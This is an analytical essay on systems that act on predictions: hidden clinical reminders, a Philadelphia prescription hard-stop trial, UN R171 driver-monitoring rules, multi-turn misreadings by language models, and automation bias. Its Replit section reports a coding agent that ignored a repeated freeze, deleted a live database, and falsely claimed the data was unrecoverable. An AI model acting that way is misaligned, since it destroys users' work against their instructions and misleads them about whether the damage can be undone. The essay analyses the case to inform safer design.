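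The shingles system still got some feedback, because it never hid reminders at a patient's first primary care visit and, during the pilot, could not hide them at walk-in visits. But these visits are not typical. In 2017 and 2018, clinicians ignored 91% of the reminders at walk-in visits and 87% at scheduled ones, so responses at walk-in visits don't reliably show how clinicians would have responded at the appointments where the software hid reminders.

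A random sample avoids this problem. Software could show clinicians one in 20 of the warnings it would otherwise hide. Because these are chosen at random, the responses to them indicate how clinicians would have responded to the rest, and each response represents about 20.

In the pilot, the software cut reminders by about 2,580 a week, so showing clinicians one in 20 of the hidden reminders would have restored 129 a week and increased the total they saw by less than 4%. If clinicians would respond to only 0.23% of the hidden reminders, as in the simulation, this sample would produce about one response every three weeks. If the rate had risen to 5%, it would produce six or seven a week, and the hospital would quickly know that something had changed.

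The sample still measures only whether clinicians respond. To find out whether the hidden reminders were right, someone would have to review some patients' records and judge whether those patients should have had the vaccine. Sampling is also unsuitable for the most serious warnings, because patients could be harmed before the hospital learned that hiding a warning was a mistake. The hospital should keep showing all of these warnings, and some systems also block the order.

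Finding the minors whom an age predictor misses is harder. In the example with one million accounts, the predictor classifies 860,000 as adult, but 5,000 of those belong to minors. If the service asked a random 10,000 of these users to prove their age, it would reach about 58 minors on average, and more than 9,900 adults would have to send a selfie or an ID with no benefit to them. Some of the minors would probably abandon their accounts rather than prove their age, so the service would also have to investigate users who refused.

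The company could find some of the predictor's errors without asking anyone for a selfie by testing it on teenagers who gave their real age when they signed up. It could remove the stated age from their data, run the predictor on the rest, and count how many it classified as adults. But teenagers who are honest about their age may use a chatbot differently from those who hide it, who are the ones the predictor is meant to find.

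## Whether the person can stop or undo the action

A system will sometimes act on a wrong prediction, whichever way its designers choose to err. The damage depends partly on whether people can stop the action or reverse it afterward. To stop it, they need the authority to overrule the system and enough time to use that authority.

To stop an action, a person must notice the mistake in time, have the authority to intervene, and have a workable way to do it. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. A driver has full authority over the brakes but may notice a stopped car too late to avoid hitting it. A doctor may see at once that software has wrongly blocked a prescription and still struggle to override the block.

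### Blocking a dangerous prescription

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are at risk of severe bleeding. Hospital software commonly warns doctors who order both, but doctors override most medication warnings. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a test of a stronger measure at two medical centers in Philadelphia. The software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers deliberately made certifying inconvenient, according to Penn Medicine, the health system where Strom worked.

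They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the block or the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5%). But after six months the university's review board ended the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic.

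The design relied on a prediction that doctors with a good reason to prescribe both drugs would put up with the inconvenience and those without one would give up. Many did put up with it, since 83 of the 194 alerts did not produce the desired response. But whether a doctor gets past an obstacle also depends on how busy they are and whether they know the way around it. Doctors did sometimes have a good reason. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year received both drugs, which was the right treatment for some of them, such as people with HIV.

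The trial's main measure could not reveal this problem because it counted a doctor giving up for ten minutes as a success, even if the doctor had a good reason to order both drugs. At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the block added about 85. There were four known delays, or one for about every 21 extra desired responses. The block was therefore worthwhile only if a delay was less than about 21 times as bad as letting one more order through, and most patients who take both drugs won't have a severe bleed.

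Accounts differ on whether the delays hurt anyone. According to Penn Medicine's announcement, none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare quotes Strom telling the Wall Street Journal's health blog that the block "actually hurt people". Strom and colleagues call the delays clinically important. None of these accounts describes a specific injury, so Strom may have counted a delay in urgent treatment as a harm in itself.

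The review board at first refused to approve the trial. It was so sure the block would work that it thought it unethical to use the old procedure on a control group. After the trial, the hospitals relied on a phone call from a pharmacist, who can hear the doctor's reason and accept it during the call. In the trial, though, the pharmacists' intervention changed far fewer orders than the block did.

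### How far a car travels before it acts

Drivers can overrule a car much more easily than people could overrule the Philadelphia researchers' block, which was deliberately made hard to overrule. In Europe, the rules for partial driving automation come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Drivers must be able to switch the system off at any time, and they can override it by braking harder than it does. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up an 11-pound weight.

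Drivers may not have enough time to stop. At 72 mph, the speed at which the Ford in Philadelphia hit a stopped car, a car travels 528 feet during a five-second wait for an alert. If the driver then takes two seconds to respond, the car travels another 211 feet. Braking hard, at 7 meters per second squared, takes a further 243 feet. Drivers who relied on the alert could not stop in time for a stationary car that was less than about 980 feet ahead when they looked away.

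Regulation 171 sets a deadline for each step from the first warning to the car's own intervention. The table applies these deadlines to a driver who looks away and never looks back, in a car that holds its speed until it intervenes.

| Step | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance covered at 72 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 528 feet |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 845 feet |
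| Instruction to take over at least the steering | 13 s | 1,373 feet |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 1,901 feet |

Manufacturers may have the car act sooner or skip steps, but a car that used all the time allowed would travel more than a third of a mile before it began to stop. The sequence can therefore protect a driver who has fainted on a clear road, but it is much too slow to avoid a stopped car already in view.

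The first series of amendments, published in September 2025 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), allows hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) but shortens the wait before the first prompt. At 130 km/h, a hands-free car must prompt its driver to watch the road within 3.5 seconds of the driver looking away. The limit rises steadily to 5 seconds as speed falls to 60 km/h. At 72 mph it is about 3.8 seconds, so the car travels about 126 feet less before the prompt than it would with a 5-second limit.

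The amendments also require the car to repeat a request immediately if the driver responds but looks away again for at least a second within the next two seconds. If the car has to begin stopping itself because the driver doesn't respond, the system must stay off for at least 30 minutes afterward.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stopped at the first sign of inattention would react faster, but it would also stop for many drivers who were about to look up. Each warning gives the driver a chance to show that the car's prediction is wrong. Suppose that of every 1,000 drivers who get a first warning, one is unconscious and the rest are awake and ignore any given warning 5% of the time. After one ignored warning, the probability that the driver is unconscious is 2%. After two it is 29%, and after three it is 89%.

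These figures are right only if an awake driver who ignores the first warning is no more likely to ignore the second. A driver absorbed in a phone call might well ignore all three, so the real probabilities would rise more slowly.

How sure the car should be before it stops depends on how much harm a needless stop could do. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes began with a car standing still on a highway, and a car that stops in its lane for an unresponsive driver creates the same hazard for the traffic behind. Under Regulation 171, a car that can propose or start lane changes must be able to move toward a slower lane or an emergency lane when it stops itself on a highway, if it can do so safely. The requirement doesn't apply to other cars, which may have to stop where they are.

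The threshold formula from the previous section shows why this ability matters. Say that a needless stop in a traffic lane is a quarter as bad as driving on with an unconscious driver. The car should then stop once the probability of unconsciousness passes 20%, which in the example happens after the second ignored warning. If the car can reach the shoulder and a needless stop there is only a hundredth as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and the car should act after the first. A safer fallback lets the car act earlier on weaker evidence. (Both thresholds ignore any harm that a stop would fail to prevent.)

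Simply switching the system off can be worse than either, because if the driver's hands are off the wheel when the car stops steering, nobody is steering. Regulation 171 gives this as an example of what manufacturers must guard against when a driver's action ends the car's assistance. When part of the system fails, the car must reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe.

Slowing down carries less risk than a full stop, because traffic behind has more time to adjust and the driver can easily reverse it by accelerating. It still carries some risk on a busy road. Under the regulation, braking must stay manageable for surrounding traffic unless safety requires harder braking.

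### Maneuvers that need no confirmation

In June 2026 a UN committee adopted a second series of amendments to UN R171 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The changes include stronger driver monitoring and rules for cars that start maneuvers by themselves off the highway or while the driver's hands are off the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

When a maneuver needs the driver's confirmation, the car proposes it and stays in its lane if the driver doesn't answer. When the car can start the maneuver itself, it only has to give notice, and it goes ahead unless the driver intervenes. The difference matters most when the car mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, because without the need for confirmation it can pull out with nobody checking the next lane. The regulation bars a car from starting a maneuver when it detects that the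 driver is disengaged, but this doesn't help when the car fails to detect it.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in January 2026, after a UN working party endorsed the draft. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the group argued that people supervise machines badly over long periods and can't be expected to step in within a split second. It added that a driver who is looking at the road may be thinking about something else.

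Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that the new freedoms brought these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety defects, which didn't answer the question. ETSC complained that the European Union has no central agency to monitor such crashes. The amendments require manufacturers to report serious incidents to the authorities that approve their cars, and these reports could eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

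A driver may also stop paying attention halfway through a maneuver, when neither continuing nor turning back is clearly safe. In May 2026 the UN working party proposed amending the original regulation to make manufacturers describe what their cars do in that situation (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The amendment would not require the cars to respond in a particular way.

### A deleted database

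Replit sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, the business community he founded. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by his count, repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

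The project was Lemkin's, so he had the right to stop the agent. But he could only try to stop it by typing messages, and nothing in the platform enforced them. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post he wrote two days after the deletion became public, complaining that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

The platform used a single database for testing and live customer data, so its designers were also relying on users to know this and take care. Lemkin's team had never imagined that testing used the live database. In later messages, the agent attributed the deletion to panic over database queries that came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its error without access to what caused it.

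The agent was also wrong about the damage. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it. He tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

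The data was recoverable, but Lemkin would have lost it for good if he had accepted the agent's answer that it wasn't. People can reverse a mistake only if they know it is reversible, and they shouldn't have to rely on the system that made the mistake to tell them.

They also have to act soon. A Replit rollback returns the whole project to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything the user has done since. Somebody who notices a deletion after a week must give up that week's work or find another way to recover the data.

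Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode could enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change, because it limits the damage even when the agent misreads or ignores an instruction.

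The software engineer Vanlightly describes a similar case from a few days after Lemkin's, in which another coding agent, Gemini CLI, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

### When an assistant should ask first

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can often ask before acting. Suppose there is a probability q that it has misread the request. Let U be the cost of undoing the result if it has, including any loss that nobody can undo, and let A be the cost of asking. If the assistant acts immediately, the expected cost is qU. If it asks, and the answer always exposes a misreading, the cost is A. It should therefore ask when

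qU > A.

Dividing both sides by U shows that the assistant should ask the user when q, its chance of having misread them, is above A/U.

Say a user asks a coding assistant to tidy up a file, and the assistant takes this to mean reformatting it. There is a 10% chance that the user meant something else, such as removing unused code. Undoing the reformatting takes a minute, and reading and answering a question takes ten seconds. Acting without asking therefore wastes six seconds on average, which is less than the ten seconds a question takes, so the assistant should go ahead.

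The same user then asks the assistant to clear out the old customer records. The assistant is 99% sure which records the user means, but there is no backup, and collecting the data again would take 100 hours. With a 1% chance of error, acting without asking would lose an hour of work on average, while asking takes ten seconds. The assistant should therefore ask, even though it is much surer of what the user wants than it was before.

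Skipping the question would make sense only if the chance that the assistant had misread the person were below one in 36,000, which is the ten seconds the question takes divided by the 100 hours a mistaken deletion would lose. No assistant can estimate its chance of misreading someone that precisely, so a designer would do better to require confirmation for every deletion of this kind than to let the assistant skip it when confident.

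A backup changes the answer even if the assistant understands the user no better. If restoring the records takes five minutes, the threshold rises to 3.3%, and an assistant with a 1% chance of being wrong can act. But this assumes that somebody will use the backup. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the user notices too late or, as nearly happened to Lemkin, wrongly concludes that recovery is impossible. A mistaken deletion then wastes about five hours on average. With a 1% chance of error, the expected loss from acting is about three minutes, so the assistant should ask.

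The downside of asking also varies. A question that takes ten seconds to answer in the afternoon could hold up an agent's work for hours if the user has gone to bed. The agent can then do the parts that are easy to reverse and leave the rest for the morning. For example, it might move the old records to an archive and ask later whether to delete them. In a car or a hospital, the downside includes whatever happens during the wait, which was the larger part of it for Strom and colleagues' four patients.

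### Approval without reading

The rule so far assumes that users read the question. If they read and understand only a fraction r of the questions they get, asking prevents only that fraction of the loss, and the condition becomes

rqU > A.

People are likely to attend to a smaller fraction of an assistant's questions as it asks more of them, just as doctors who see too many alerts start to ignore them. An assistant that considers each question in isolation will therefore ask too often.

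Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day. Mistakes in 195 of them are trivial to fix. The other five are hard to undo, and each has a 2% chance of being based on a misreading that would take ten hours to repair. The expected loss from those five is one hour a day.

If the agent asks about all 200 actions, the user might read only one request in five and click "approve" on the rest. If each request takes ten seconds when the user reads it and two seconds when they don't, the requests take 12 minutes a day. They also prevent 12 minutes of expected loss, a fifth of the total, so the user gains nothing. If the agent asks only about the five risky actions and the user reads 90% of those requests, the requests take less than a minute and prevent 54 minutes of loss.

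If the user approves the deletion without reading the prompt, the approval can also do harm by looking like consent. Anyone who reviews the record later will see that the user agreed and may conclude that the agent understood the request correctly.

According to Replit's documentation, its agent works on a development database separate from the live one, and the user decides when to publish the app. Publishing applies the agent's structural changes to the live database, including any deleted tables and columns, so a user who publishes without checking those changes could still delete live data.

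Designers can make people pay attention by making approval take more effort, such as having users type the name of the table they are about to delete. The Philadelphia block did this for prescriptions. It changed far more orders than the usual procedure did, but it also delayed treatment for patients whose doctors had good reason to go ahead. The extra effort suits a deletion that can wait much better than a drug that a patient needs now.

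## How a wrong guess about intent persists in a conversation

Users often state only part of what they want at first. Asking about every gap would soon become tiresome, so the assistant guesses and builds its reply on the guess. A wrong guess often persists even after the user corrects it by saying more, because the assistant keeps drawing on its own earlier replies.

### The assistant's replies as evidence

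At each turn, a chatbot's language model usually processes the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. If an early reply assumed something the user never said, that assumption is part of the text the model uses to produce the next one.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complicated data, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model's new code kept a setting from its UMAP code that was wrong for t-SNE. When the researchers removed the model's previous reply, it wrote correct code.

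An assistant that treats its own replies as evidence of what the user meant can keep a wrong guess even after the user contradicts it. Suppose an assistant gives a request a 60% chance of meaning A and a 40% chance of meaning B, and twice replies as if the request meant A. Those replies contain no new information about the user, but if the assistant counts each one as evidence that favors A by two to one, its belief in A rises to 86%. The user then sends a message that favors B by three to one. The assistant should now give B a probability of 67%, but because it counted its own replies, it gives A that probability instead.

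Language models don't do this sum explicitly, but researchers have measured a similar effect. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states it as an inequality for tasks that a user reveals bit by bit:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U).

On average, a model is less likely to be right about the user's intent when it sees its own earlier replies along with the user's messages than when it sees only the user's messages. A perfect reasoner would never do worse with more text, because it could ignore whatever was useless. This drop in accuracy therefore means that models give their earlier replies too much weight.

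### One task, several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this matters by taking tasks that models could usually do and splitting the instructions into pieces. In one task, a school math problem, the model must work out how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

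In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt. If the model answers before the user mentions melting, it will probably give three hours. The conversation then contains a complete solution that leaves out melting, and the model has to revise it when the user adds that fact.

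The researchers split the instructions for 600 tasks into pieces. The tasks were of six kinds, including programming, database queries and document summaries. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, scores averaged 39% lower in the split conversations than when the model got the original instructions in one message.

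The models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the reworded pieces as a list in a single message, so the rewording did not cause the problem. Performance suffers when a new piece of information changes the whole answer, which doesn't happen in every long task. Two models translated a document about equally well whether it arrived all at once or two sentences at a time, because each new sentence left the earlier translations unchanged.

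Another test by Laban and colleagues comes close to isolating the damage done by the earlier turns. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the list of pieces in one message and 59.1 in split conversations. When the user ended a split conversation by restating every piece, it scored 76.6. That last message contained everything in the original list, so most of the 14-point shortfall from 90.9 must have come from the earlier conversation.

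### Lost ability and lost consistency

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer do some tasks or because it does tasks less consistently. Suppose a model always solves nine out of ten tasks when it gets each in one message, but averages 60% in conversation. It might now solve six tasks every time and the other four never, or it might still be able to solve all nine but succeed in only six or seven out of ten attempts at each.

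Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times to separate loss of ability from inconsistency. They measured ability as a model's 90th-percentile score, and inconsistency as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When the instructions were split across several turns, ability fell by 16% and inconsistency rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a model's good and bad runs on the same task.

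So the models had mostly kept the ability to do the tasks, and much depended on how a particular conversation happened to go. Setting the randomness of both the assistant and the simulated user to its minimum did not solve this, and the gap for the two models tested was still around 30 points. Even at that setting, a model's output varies slightly, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

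A user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong may still succeed by trying again, because the model has mainly lost consistency rather than ability. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend collecting all the requirements into one message and starting a new conversation.

### What early answers do

In the programming and math tasks, the models' average score was 30.9 when they first proposed a full solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first proposed one in the last fifth.

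The models chose when to answer, so this comparison can't prove that answering early caused the low scores. The tasks on which models answered early may have been harder in other ways. But a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so models that started answering early had more chances to get one, yet they still did worse.

The answers also show traces of old guesses. In three of the four tasks that Laban and colleagues checked, each attempt tended to be longer than the last. Even working programs were 27% longer when written over a conversation than when written from a single message. The researchers attribute this to models adding to their earlier solutions without removing the assumptions in them.

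In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the errors more directly. They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model usually solved the same problem from one message, and had GPT-4o classify the cause of each failure. It attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. These proportions depend on GPT-4o's judgment. But the researchers also found that a model's final answer resembled its previous reply about as closely when that reply had misled it as when it had helped, so the models were not selectively keeping what was sound.

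In some of these conversations, the user began with a complete problem that contained wrong numbers and then corrected them one at a time. Models often kept using their original reasoning even after these explicit corrections, so a user can't assume that saying "no, it's five" has replaced the old value everywhere.

### How newer models compare

The 39% figure describes models from 2025 and earlier. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations in which the user could also revise a detail or switch to a related task. The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy. Each kind of change happened twice per conversation.

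| What the user did | Math | Database queries | Document search | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated everything in one message | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Revealed details gradually | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Revised details | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switched tasks | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revealing the details of a math problem gradually now lowers scores only slightly. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on problems from the same collection, though the comparison is rough because their simulated users split the problems into more pieces. The improvement doesn't extend to every task, since GPT 5.5 lost 19 points on document search when details arrived gradually. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because the programming column covers only 50 tasks.

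With all three kinds of change, the reported relative drops were up to roughly 30%. Some models did much worse on search and programming. Three scored zero on programming, though one of them, GPT 5.1, often used up its allowance of tool calls, which is a different problem from misreading the user.

Switching tasks was usually the hardest change on math and database queries, probably because the model has to discard more of what came before. When asked after each turn of a math conversation what the user currently wanted, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time with two gradual revelations and 82% with two switches. Losing track of what the user wants is only part of the failure. On database queries, GPT 5.5 scored 80% from a single message and 65% after task switches. Including a correct statement of what the user wanted in every turn raised the 65% to 75%, which left about a third of the loss.

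In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied assistants that search a collection of documents before they answer. In 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, answer quality was 11.7% lower on average, and 21% lower in the worst settings, when clues arrived one at a time and each search used all the user's messages so far. As in the 2025 study, the models mainly became less consistent. The gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%, while the best runs lost only 1.9 points.

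One model, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points on average. But its results varied almost twice as much from run to run, so a user could not count on any single conversation going well.

Part of the loss in this study was unrelated to the assistant's earlier replies, because rewording a question as a series of clues also changed which documents the search found. But even when the search found every document needed for the answer, the score was 11.6 points lower for conversations than for single questions.

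### Training a model to wait

If a model can do a task from one message, it can in principle be its own teacher. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used this idea to train five small open models on math problems.

In the first stage, each model learned from example conversations in which the assistant waited or asked for missing facts until it had all the information. Each example ended with a correct answer the model itself had given when it received the whole problem in a single message.

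The second stage ran two copies of the model on the same problem. The teacher copy got all the facts at once, while the student copy got them over several turns and wrote its own replies along the way. Training then moved the student's next-word probabilities closer to the teacher's at each word of the final answer. Both copies had the same facts by then, so the student was learning to answer as if the earlier conversation had not misled it.

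The training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap between conversations and single messages. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% in conversation, compared with 71.5% from a single message before training. The first stage, which taught the model to wait, raised it to 55.6%, or about two-fifths of the way. This supports the idea that early answers do real damage, but most of the improvement came from learning to answer well at the end of a conversation. Instructions to wait and separate checks on whether the model was ready to answer helped far less than the training.

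The result has limits. The largest of the five models had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and the test used only about 100 problems. The smallest model's accuracy on problems stated in one message fell from 60.2% to 52.6% when the message gave the facts as a list. The simulated user was cooperative and never changed goals, although one model had similar accuracy in a preliminary test with users who corrected false numbers.

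### Which interpretation to throw away

Training reduces misreadings but won't eliminate them, so an assistant also needs a way to recover. The simplest is to delete all its earlier replies. This sometimes works, but users often refer to those replies. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, the assistant had given a list of references and the user said the second one was not working. Without the list, the assistant could not know which reference the user meant. Starting the conversation over also discards what the assistant understood correctly.

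*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a more selective method called Loci, which records the assistant's interpretation of each exchange separately from the words. In the paper's example, an assistant looking for a flight asks what departure time would suit the user, who replies, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant stores this as "before 6 p.m." and rules out every evening flight, so every flight it proposes will be wrong, however carefully it handles the rest of the conversation.

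When the user rejects a proposal, the assistant learns that something is wrong but not which interpretation caused it. Loci works backward from the options. If the user wanted a particular flight, every stored interpretation that excludes it must be mistaken. Suppose the assistant has also recorded that the user wants a direct flight, and there are four flights.

| Flight | Departure | Stops | Interpretation that excludes it |
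|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 p.m. | None | None (the user has rejected this flight) |
| B | 7 p.m. | None | "Before 6 p.m." |
| C | 9 p.m. | None | "Before 6 p.m." |
| D | 2 p.m. | One | "Direct flights only" |

With flight A ruled out, B, C and D remain. The assistant misread the departure time if the user wants B or C, and the requirement about stops if the user wants D. If exactly one interpretation is wrong, and the assistant has no other reason to favor a flight or distrust an interpretation, the probability is 2/3 that the mistake is about the time and 1/3 that it is about stops.

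Loci also allows for several mistakes at once. For each interpretation i, it adds up the probabilities of all the options that the interpretation excludes:

cᵢ = Σ b(x)[1 − ℓᵢ(x)].

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants option x, given the stored interpretations and the rejection. The term ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if interpretation i allows x and 0 if it excludes x.

Suppose there is also a flight E, which leaves at 8 p.m. and has one stop, so both interpretations exclude it. If each interpretation has a 90% chance of being right, B, C and D each get a weight of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, because each requires one mistake. E requires two mistakes and gets 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The weights add up to 0.28. Dividing the weight of the flights each interpretation excludes by that total gives a 68% probability that the interpretation of the time is wrong and a 36% probability that the one about stops is wrong.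 These add up to more than 100% because both could be wrong.

Loci then keeps the most suspect interpretation if its probability of being wrong is low, removes it without asking if the probability is high, and checks with the user if the probability is in between. The researchers set the two cutoffs by trying different values on other conversations, to balance the nuisance of a question against the risk of discarding something true. With cutoffs of 20% and 80%, for example, the assistant would ask whether the user really wanted to leave before 6 p.m. If the user said no, it could offer B or C, and it would still look for direct flights.

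### How well the repair works

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a version of the game 20 Questions in which they corrupted some of the assistant's interpretations. At the highest error rate, each interpretation had a 50% chance of being corrupted. In the failed games at that rate, the interpretation Loci rated most likely to be wrong was in fact wrong 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method. That method counts options as in the four-flight example, which assumes a single mistake, and it did about as well as Loci when mistakes were rare.

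Llama 3.1 8B then played both the assistant and the user in free-form conversations, where misreadings arose on their own. After a first wrong guess, an assistant using Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than one using the best alternative, depending on the subject of the game.

The researchers also asked the same Llama model to identify its own misreadings. When the assistant checked every suspected misreading with the user, it needed 41% fewer turns with Loci's ranking than with the model's own. Replit's agent similarly misjudged its own mistake when it wrongly told its user that a deleted database could not be recovered.

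Loci's advantage shrinks when there is little to lose by starting again. In dialogues about requirements such as a hotel's price and area, Loci recovered in an average of 2.63 turns, compared with 3.17 for an assistant that discarded everything. Removing every suspect item without asking was even faster than Loci's usual mix of removing and asking, probably because the assistant could restore anything it had wrongly removed by asking one short question.

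### What the repair depends on

Loci needs a complete list of the things the user might want, which is realistic for flights or hotel rooms but much less so for an essay or advice. It also assumes that the user's goal stays the same. If someone asks for a morning flight and then decides that the evening would be better, they may reject a proposal that matched their original request. Loci would then look for a misreading that hadn't happened.

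Correcting a wrong guess depends above all on the user noticing that the answer is wrong and rejecting it. A wrong assumption inside a long program or a tax calculation is harder to notice than a wrong flight time, and if the user accepts the result, the assistant gets no signal to look for a mistake.

Simulated users probably make recovering from a wrong guess look easier than it is. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* that language models playing users tend to cooperate until they reach their goal, whereas real people often get confused or lose trust and leave. They gave models 735 real conversations that users had abandoned and asked after each exchange whether the user would stop there. GPT 5.4 picked the right moment in 3.9% of the conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, did so in 10.7%.

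The number of turns a repair method saves with simulated users is an incomplete measure of how much it would help real ones. Suppose an assistant's first proposal is wrong in 100 conversations. A simulated user might reject it every time. If 40 real users left without a word and 20 accepted the wrong answer, the method could help at most the remaining 40, however quickly it found the mistake.

In programming, automatic tests can detect some mistakes. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, asked six models to write a program and then change it seven times while keeping everything that already worked. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had been correct. The researchers then ran the original tests after every change. If the new code failed, the system went back to the last version that had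 passed and let the model try once more. This raised the quality of DeepSeek-V3's final programs from 75.8% to 87.9% without a user having to spot the fault. But such tests can catch a misreading of the request only if whoever wrote them understood it correctly.

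## What happens when people rely on the system or learn its limits

A chatbot's misreading can last until the user notices it. The designers of driver assistance and clinical decision support also count on a person to catch the system's mistakes. That expectation is a prediction about human behavior, and it can become less accurate as people use the system.

### How a better system can let more errors through

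Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and people catch 90% of its errors. The other tenth get through, which is 0.5% of all cases. If people catch only 40% of the errors, 3% of cases end in an uncaught error. In symbols, the share that gets through is

e(1 − c),

where e is the system's error rate and c is the share of its errors that people catch.

Now suppose a new version errs in only 2% of cases, but people trust it more and catch only 40% of its errors. Errors then get through in 1.2% of cases, more than twice as often as with the old version, when people caught 90% of the errors. If people still caught only 40%, the new version would have to err in fewer than about 0.83% of cases to let through fewer errors than the old one.

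People can have good reasons to check less as a system improves. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and catches 90% of errors, and each uncaught error wastes 30 minutes of the user's time. With an error rate of 5%, checking saves 1.35 minutes per answer on average, so it is worthwhile. At 2% it saves only 0.54 minutes, so a sensible user stops. The share of answers with an uncaught error rises from 0.5% to 2%, but the user loses less time overall, 0.6 minutes per answer instead of 1.15. The user's choice becomes a problem when somebody else bears the harm, such as a doctor's patient or the people in a car stopped ahead of the driver.

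Rare errors are also harder to notice, as rare road hazards were in the video experiments described earlier. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. In a 2010 review summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this bias to how people divide their attention.

### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers still often have to intervene when using partial driving automation. AAA (2025), the US motoring organization, tested five cars in heavy highway traffic and recorded a notable event every 9.1 minutes on average. The driver had to intervene in 85% of these events.

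The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, and MIT's AgeLab ran two field studies of how drivers change as they get used to partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarizes both. One of the studies, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 first-time users of partial automation who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month.

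At the time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it showed a message on the central screen. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, it added sounds. Finally, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts. Of these, 72 escalated beyond the first message and 16 ended in a lockout.

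| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that stopped at the first message, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of an alert that did not escalate | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the alert began | 80% | 43% |

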